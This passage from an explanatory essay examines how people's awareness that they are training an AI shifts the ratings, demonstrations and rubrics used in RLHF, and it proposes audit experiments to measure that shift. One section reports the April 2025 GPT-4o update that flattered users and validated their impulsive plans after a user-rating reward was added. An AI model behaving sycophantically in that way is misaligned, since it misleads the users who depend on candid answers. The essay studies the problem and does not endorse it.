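| Recorded behaviour | Often not | Yes, if it personalises the service | High for their own recommendations, low for other people's | Often, if personalised | Little |
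| AI feedback guided by written principles | The people who write the principles do | Yes, as employees of the developer | Very high for a few authors | Yes, between versions | Partial, from human reviews |
| Automatically checked rewards | The people who write the tasks and tests do | Usually little | High on their own tasks | Sometimes | Yes, if the test is right |

In pipelines that rank high in the table, awareness has many opportunities to change the model. The change may still be small in some projects, and it is not necessarily bad.

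### Live feedback, demonstrations and rubrics

Live feedback is the most exposed because the same person knows about the training, supplies most of the data and can watch the results. If a trainer becomes impatient with a slow robot, the impatience directly affects what the robot learns next, and there are no other trainers to balance it. But the trainer can often see that something has gone wrong and correct it, which a rater working on a model to be released next year cannot do.

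Demonstrations affect the model more simply than comparisons do. If the share of example answers that advise seeing a doctor rises from 60% to 70%, a model that imitates them perfectly will give that advice 70% of the time. Imitation has no equivalent of dividing by β, so it does not enlarge the shift in the same way.

Long tasks bring a different danger. Zhang and colleagues explain that an imitating learner's small errors take it into situations the demonstrator never showed, where it makes more errors. People who want to set a good example could make this worse. A driver who knows that an AI will learn from the recording may keep carefully to the middle of the lane. The recording would look better than ordinary driving, but the AI would never see how to recover after drifting out of the lane.

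DAgger, a method the survey also describes, has demonstrators supply the right actions for situations the learner itself has reached. This fills the gap, but it also shows demonstrators which kinds of situations the learner gets into, so their examples may become more like lessons.

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to a question, usually with points for each. An expert writes it, and an AI model can then use it to grade every answer the chatbot gives during training. A rater who picks the more cautious of two answers adds one comparison to a large dataset, while a doctor who adds "advises the user to see a doctor" to a rubric affects the grade of every answer to that question. If grades run from 0 to 1, the criterion is worth 0.1, and β is 0.1, then the criterion multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives an answer that meets it by about 2.7.

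Experts who write rubrics have little reason to report what they would casually prefer, because they are describing what an answer ought to contain, which is usually what the developer wants. But doctors may also care about how the public sees their profession, or worry about being blamed if the chatbot gives bad advice, and so demand more caution than they would show with their own patients. A second doctor reviewing the rubric may share these concerns and see nothing wrong with it.

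### Paid comparisons, user ratings and recorded behaviour

Paid raters usually know what their work is for, but each supplies a small part of the data and most will never see how it was used. The main danger is a reaction they share, such as assuming that the company wants caution.

Users who rate a chatbot's answers have a more direct interest in the model than paid raters, but they may know less about its training. eMarketer reports that Anthropic began training on conversations with free and paying users unless they opted out, and that users might accept the new terms without realising what they had agreed to. The results of *Opting In?* suggest that such users may behave much as they did before.

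In such a system, the awareness effect would come mostly from a minority of users. Suppose 20% of users read the explanation and shift from 60% to 70% in favour of the cautious answer, while the rest stay at 60%. The overall share becomes 62%, and the score gap rises from 0.41 to 0.49. With β at 0.1, this still multiplies the odds of the cautious answer by about 2.3. The shift also gives more influence to people who read explanations, who may differ from other users in many ways.

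Pipelines that train on recorded behaviour vary widely in how exposed they are. Someone whose keyboard corrections train a shared model may never think about it, while listeners on a music service have some idea that their clicks matter and can see their recommendations change. In the experiment by Cen and colleagues, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. Telling participants that the algorithm counted likes raised the share reporting a change by 23 percentage points, and telling them that it counted listening time raised it by 16. Some participants who were told about neither also reported a change, perhaps because they were getting used to the player.

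People can also keep behaviour out of the data. Several of these participants said they used private browsing to look at things without affecting their recommendations. The platform then has an accurate record of what they did while logged in, but an incomplete one of their interests.

### People inside the automated pipelines

Laboratories combine many of these methods. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it first trains its models on ideal answers written by people or by existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with several kinds of reward. The rewards depend on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI does not say how much weight each reward gets, and it may have changed the process since May 2025.

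Other companies seem to use a similar mixture, judging by Lambert's 2025 account of RLHF and Meta's 2026 plan to learn from its employees' keystrokes. Automation has reduced the share of judgements that people make one at a time, but it has given some people's decisions a much wider effect.

With AI feedback, a model compares two answers according to principles that people have written. Adding one sentence to those principles, such as "prefer the answer that shows more concern for the user's safety", may change thousands of labels. People write these principles expecting an AI model to follow them, so it makes little sense to look for a baseline in which they don't know they are training one.

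Ordinary raters can still influence this process indirectly. The model that compares answers may have learned from human comparisons, and the developer may choose it because it agrees with human raters. If those raters were more cautious because they knew about the training, the model would learn their caution or be more likely to be chosen for sharing it. It would then apply that caution to far more answers than the raters could have read.

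Automatic checks are the least exposed to an awareness effect. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what anyone hopes the model will become. Shapira and colleagues argue that a bias in this kind of reward is best seen as a mistake in specifying the check, whereas a reward learned from people's preferences can be biased because those preferences were biased.

Someone still has to choose the problems and write the tests. A programmer who knows that a model will train against a test may add cases to catch shortcuts that no human colleague would try. This awareness probably improves the data, but it could also narrow what the model learns if programmers favour problems that are easy to check over the kind they meet at work. Two programs that pass the same tests earn the same reward even if one is much harder to read, so developers who care about readability need another way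 to judge it.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company finished the release on 25 April. By 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

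OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, it said the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

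An invented example shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 2 points lower in user ratings. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If the main reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins with the same scores, by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points.

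OpenAI's tests before the release did not prevent the problem. None of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but it judged their reaction partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If people reward flattery in training, they are likely to reward it in such a trial too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had seemed to like it.

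The episode is good evidence that user ratings can help change a deployed model's behavior, in this case in a service with 500 million weekly users. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how OpenAI used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update without the new reward.

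The episode does not show that users knew they were training GPT-4o, let alone that they intended to. Someone who pressed thumbs-up after a compliment may simply have enjoyed it, and would have done the same if OpenAI had discarded the rating. In that case the awareness effect was zero. Users who did think about the training might have marked down flattery that they enjoyed but did not want the model to learn. To find out, OpenAI would have to remind a random group of users that their ratings train the model, and see whether they rate flattering answers higher or lower than other users do.

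## Whether the change should be corrected, and how

If such a test found that reminded users rate flattery lower, OpenAI would have to decide whether to train on ratings from people who were just enjoying a chat or from people who were thinking about what the model should learn. Measuring the awareness effect does not settle that choice, and a developer who removes the effect without considering which ratings are better may throw away the more useful evidence.

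### Baseline behaviour or considered judgement

A model meant to predict people's behavior has to learn what they do when they aren't trying to teach. If it learns from trainers who refuse more low offers than they ordinarily would, it will underestimate how often people accept such offers. An agent that learned from the same trainers to bargain for a user would turn down money the user would have taken. Treiman and colleagues also point out that people define fairness differently, and that trainers may teach an AI a version that is neither the best one nor widely shared.

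The opposing view is that trainers were never supposed to report their ordinary preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that raters in RLHF usually judge things like how well a response follows the instructions or whether it is harmful. The researchers call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements because they concern how well something meets a standard, not how much the rater would like to have it. A restaurant inspector can give full marks to a kitchen whose food they would never order. On this view, a rater who thinks about the strangers who will use the model understands the job better than one who picks whichever answer was more fun to read.

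Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would personally enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most of them saying yes. Those answers are good evidence of what users would enjoy, but whether the chatbot should produce the stories also depends on the law and on the copyright owners. Someone who remembers that the answer will shape a public system might say no for that reason, and that answer would be closer to what the developer needs to know.

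The right view of a refused $2 offer therefore depends on what the model is for. The extra refusals would distort a forecast, but a model that will make offers to the public can learn from them what people consider acceptable. An agent that answers offers for one person doesn't need to learn other people's habits or principles, because the developer can ask that person for the lowest offer they would take.

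But people who know they are training an AI do not necessarily think harder about their answers. Treiman and colleagues concluded that trainers in their 2025 experiments relied on intuition, and paid raters may guess what the client wants. A changed answer therefore needs supporting evidence before it is called considered judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues list some signs of a genuine preference: people give the same answer at a later date and under equivalent wordings, the answer predicts what they choose, and it fits their related attitudes. Stability over time is weak evidence here because habits can also last, and former trainers kept rejecting low offers after the training had ended.

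Baseline behaviour is also less reliable than it sounds. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of research suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, they react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing. If raters work like this, the uninformed group's answers are what people choose without considering the future model, rather than a truer preference that the training message covers up.

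A choice that will train a model has different consequences from one that won't, so a sensible person may answer differently when told about the training. This makes the training message more than a change of wording, such as giving a mortality rate instead of the survival rate, which describes the same facts. People also don't invent their preferences entirely on the spot. In *Aligning to Illusions*, some raters who failed to report that the experimenters had swapped their chosen answer still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

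Both kinds of data also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes such training data as a snapshot, which a deployed model continues to reflect as its users and the world change.

### Self-driving cars and the case for rules

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys about cars that must sometimes kill either their passengers or pedestrians. People's moral views conflicted with their plans as buyers.

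| What the survey asked | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 182 | 76% said yes |
| How likely are you to buy a car that protects its passengers at all costs? | 259 | Median 50 out of 100 |
| How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a family member to save more people? | 259 | Median 19 out of 100 |
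| How likely are you to buy a car if the government does not regulate such choices? | 393 | Median 59 out of 100 |
| How likely are you to buy a car if the government requires it to minimise deaths? | 393 | Median 21 out of 100 |

The moral view was fairly robust. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives it would save. Approval fell when people imagined a family member in the car, but stayed above the middle of the scale.

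These surveys show how much could depend on which answer a developer collects. A car would protect its passengers if it learned from people's purchases, but sacrifice them if it learned from their moral judgements. The surveys do not measure the awareness effect, because nobody in them was training an AI.

It also isn't obvious which measure is the baseline. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put people in a virtual car and made them decide whom to hit. Drivers generally spared as many of the simulated people as they could, which is closer to what survey respondents called moral than to what they said they would buy. But nobody could get hurt in the simulation, and the surveys asked about buying a product that wasn't yet for sale, so neither measured what people do when their own lives are at risk.

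Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Most people think everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is tempted by the car that protects them. Individual purchases cannot resolve the dilemma, but a rule that binds every manufacturer could. However, participants mostly opposed such a law and said they would be much less likely to buy the cars it covered.

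Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 900 of a country's 1,000 yearly road deaths, and a rule that they must minimise deaths would prevent another five a year. If the rule delayed the switch to self-driving cars by one year, 900 more people would die, and the rule would take 180 years to save that many. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a government that prefers the moral answer still needs an accurate forecast of what buyers will do.

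Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly against treating the sum of people's choices as the goal. If most raters don't notice that an image is demeaning to some group, giving every rater an equal vote teaches the model to ignore the harm. A developer could instead give more weight to the people most affected or, in the copyright example, give the owners a veto. The researchers want the people with a stake in an AI system to agree on standards suited to its role. Ratings would then serve only as information about how to meet those standards.

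One advantage of explicit standards is that anyone can read them and object. But somebody has to decide who negotiates them, and participants who know they are shaping an AI can push for their own interests, just as raters can. The standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for a good assistant, such as respecting the user's autonomy, are also general enough that a developer would still need examples of what they mean in practice. Those examples would probably come from people who know how the examples will be used.

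Their account of assistants suggests using different evidence for the two things an assistant has to learn. Baseline behaviour is the natural evidence for what each user wants, while trainers' considered judgements are better suited to teaching the assistant what counts as helping someone well.

### Auditing raters with a told/not-told comparison

A company can run an experiment to measure how large the effect is among its own raters. It hires new raters, who all judge the same pairs of answers for the same pay, and tells a randomly chosen half that their choices will train a model. The other half should see an equally prominent notice about some other true use, such as a comparison of two products. Otherwise the experiment would also pick up the effect of reminding people that somebody will use their choices.

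The company can honestly leave one group uninformed about training if it never trains on that group's answers. The uninformed players in the 2023 experiments by Treiman and colleagues did not train an AI, so not mentioning training did not mislead them about how their choices would be used. The company can keep the uninformed group's answers out of training without weakening the measurement, because the awareness effect depends on what people believe.

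The number of answers the company needs depends on the size of the shift it wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups who choose, say, the more cautious answer, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. For a shift from 60% to 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or 353. A slightly more careful version gives 356, so 360 per group is a reasonable target. Detecting smaller shifts takes many more answers. The company would need about 1,470 per group for a shift from 60% to 65%, and about 9,300 for one from 60% to 62%.

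These figures assume that answers are independent, but answers from the same rater are not. If each rater gives m answers, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the company must multiply the number of answers it needs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 1,040 answers from 52 raters if each rater gives 20 answers, or about 3,900 answers from 39 raters if each gives 100. At this correlation, the company needs at least 36 raters per group, however many answers each one gives.

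The company should compare how much raters disagree within each group as well as what they choose on average, because opposite reactions can cancel out in the average. It should also decide in advance which kinds of answer it expects to gain or lose support, since with enough comparisons some difference will turn up by chance.

Existing raters make a poor uninformed group because their changed behaviour may persist when no AI is learning from them, as it did among the former trainers in Treiman and colleagues' study. If they still choose the cautious answer 68% of the time, the gap between the groups shrinks from ten points to two. With 360 answers per group, the company would then have only about a 9% chance of detecting it.

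New recruits may also guess the truth. If 40% of the uninformed group suspect that they are training a model, and choose as the informed group does, the group's average will be 64% and the measured gap six points. The company can ask everyone at the end what they believed. If all the informed raters believed the message, it raised the share of believers from 40% to 100%, or 60 percentage points, and dividing the six-point gap by 0.6 gives the full ten-point effect. This calculation is valid only if the message changes answers through this belief alone. If it also makes people feel watched, the corrected figure will include that effect too.

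An audit gives the average effect for one task and one group of raters. It does not identify which individual answers changed. A developer who wanted baseline scores could extend the Bradley–Terry formula by adding a term for whether the rater knew:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + t × (d_A − d_B))))

Here t is 1 for informed raters and 0 for the rest, and d is how much knowing about the training adds to an answer's score. After fitting the formula to both groups, the developer can set t to 0 to get the baseline. But the uninformed group's ratings would then help train a reward model, which breaks the promise that made the audit honest.

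### Collecting data without mentioning training

In the European Union, a developer cannot legally drop the promise and tell people nothing if it can link their answers to them. Article 13 of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires an organisation that collects personal data from someone to tell them at the time what it intends to use the data for. A company that already plans to train on people's ratings must therefore tell them so when it collects the ratings.

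A company may think of using data for training only after collecting them. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to be informed (transparency) (Article 13 & 14 GDPR)*, it must then inform people before the new use begins. Such data are about as close to baseline behaviour as a company can lawfully get, because nobody had training in mind when people produced them. But a company can't set out to collect them, because it would then already have training in mind.

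European lawmakers are negotiating changes to the GDPR, though mainly to a different requirement. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes a plan to let companies train AI on personal data without consent on the basis of "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on their version, which keeps people's right to object. It is not yet law, and the Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

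A company that relies on legitimate interest does not need people's consent, but under Article 13 as it stands, it must still tell them what their data are for. Those who pay attention will therefore still know, and some of them will drop out.

Another part of the governments' text may matter to laboratories that buy ratings from a supplier. According to KIberblick, data with names replaced by codes would not count as personal data for a buyer who cannot identify the people behind them. The supplier who hired the raters could still identify them, so it would have to tell them what their answers were for.

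Research ethics is less strict than this. Ethics boards often let researchers withhold the purpose of a low-risk study and explain it afterwards. All the participants in the 2023 ultimatum-game experiments gave informed consent, and the university's ethics board approved the design. Hiding a real use of people's data is harder to justify, because it denies people who would have refused, like the photographers who left Unsplash, the chance to do so.

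A company could also nominally comply with a notice so dull that few people read it. People who agree to AI training without reading the explanation seem to behave much as if they did not know about it, so this might produce data close to the baseline, but only because people had not understood what they agreed to. None of these approaches would work with professional raters and demonstrators, who can usually tell what the job is for.

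### Asking two questions instead of one

If a single answer mixes what people would do with what they think an AI should do, a developer can ask about each separately. The developer could ask a player who receives a $2 offer whether they would take it, and then what an AI should offer a stranger in the same position. The player might take the $2 but say the AI should offer at least $4.

Bonnefon and colleagues found that people can answer such questions differently. They asked 267 participants to divide 100 points among several ways of programming a car, once for how moral each program was, once for how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and once for how likely they were to buy a car that used it. A program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for likelihood of buying.

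The method has weaknesses. People asked "What would you do?" may predict that they would behave better than they do. Whichever question comes first can influence the answer to the other, because people like to appear consistent. The developer can randomise the order to detect this, or put each question to a different group, but with separate groups the developer cannot tell whether the same person holds both views. A trainer with something to gain may also give a selfish answer to "What should the AI do?" When people stood to profit from a machine's reports of die rolls, about half chose dishonest training data for it.

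The question about the AI also needs to specify what role the AI has. People might want an AI negotiating for them to press hard and one working for a public benefits office to be generous, so their answers to "What should an AI offer?" would depend on which role they had in mind.

### Rewording the question and training the raters

Changing a question takes almost no effort, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how much effect it has in their delivery-vehicle game. They asked nine people each question in one version of the experiment and ten people in another. In the second version, the game had tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly.

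| Question | What the researchers hoped people would judge by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | Nothing in particular | Used for comparison |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points earned so far | Small shift in that direction (p < 0.05) |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Points lost through poor choices | Small shifts, not statistically significant |
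| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" (tunnel version only) | Points earned plus prospects at the end of the route | No significant shift in that direction, but people judged more by the quality of the decisions (p < 0.05) |

In the version without tunnels, a learning algorithm recovered near-optimal driving more often when it used data from either new question. With tunnels, the results were mixed for the question about decision-making. The groups were tiny, so these experiments give little evidence of how large the effects are. The unintended shift in the last row is still a useful warning, because a developer who reworded a question without testing it would not have noticed the shift.

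Training raters is a stronger intervention, but its effects may not carry over to new tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge routes in the delivery game, then had them rate routes in an unfamiliar game about a spaceship. People taught to count points earned kept doing so (p < 0.01), but those taught to judge by lost points were no closer to that method than untrained people were. The researchers suspect that the harder calculation tired them out. Untrained people also already judged largely by the quality of decisions, which left less room for improvement.

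None of these interventions was meant to counter the awareness effect. The obvious way to counter it would be to give raters an instruction such as "Choose the answer you would want for yourself, and ignore what the model may learn from it". No published experiment seems to have tested this. The instruction could work, or it could remind raters of what they are supposed to ignore, so a company's audit would benefit from a third group that receives it.

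A developer who wants considered judgements has to be just as specific. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater can answer consistently, so asking the same question twice will not reveal the misunderstanding. Detailed instructions reduce it, but the more closely they specify the answer, the more the data reflect the views of whoever wrote the instructions.

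### Modelling what the trainer is trying to do

A developer can try to work out why people changed their answers instead of preventing the change. COACH does this in a limited way, since it is built on the assumption that feedback depends on how well the learner has been behaving. A fuller model would estimate how much each response reflects the rater's own liking for the answer, a wish to set an example, and a guess about what the company wants.

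Data from informed raters alone cannot show how large each part is, because different mixtures of motives can produce the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a more general form of this problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann demonstrated in 2018. Even an algorithm that favours simple explanations cannot rule out absurd ones, such as the theory that people always choose what they want least.

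The developer therefore needs outside information. Comparing raters who are told about the training with raters who aren't shows how much of the caution appears only when people know, but those raters could be cautious because they want to teach the AI or because they want to please the company. To separate those two motives, the developer would also have to vary what raters think the company wants, and would need another experiment for each additional motive.

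Raters who care about caution may also exaggerate it if they learn that the developer discounts it. Taking a median across raters limits what one person can gain by exaggerating, but it doesn't remove a shift that they all share.

### Replacing raters with AI feedback

A developer can avoid raters' reactions by using AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and the developer then trains it on the revisions. This still depends on human choices, but the people who write the principles make them instead of the raters.

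This can still be an improvement, because a shared lean towards caution is almost impossible to see in 100,000 comparisons, whereas anyone can read a principle about caution and argue with it. Principles also suit the view that trainers should state what an AI ought to do, since the people who write them are asked only for that. They suit the other view badly, because a forecasting model cannot learn from a principle how often people accept $3.

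The people who write the principles may have their own worries, such as lawsuits, bad publicity or lost customers, and a small team at one company is likely to share them. Collective Constitutional AI, a variant that involves the public, brings in more points of view, but these people also know that they are writing for an AI. A developer could test whether that matters by randomly assigning half of them to write principles for an AI assistant and half to write principles for a human employee in the same job, then comparing the two sets.
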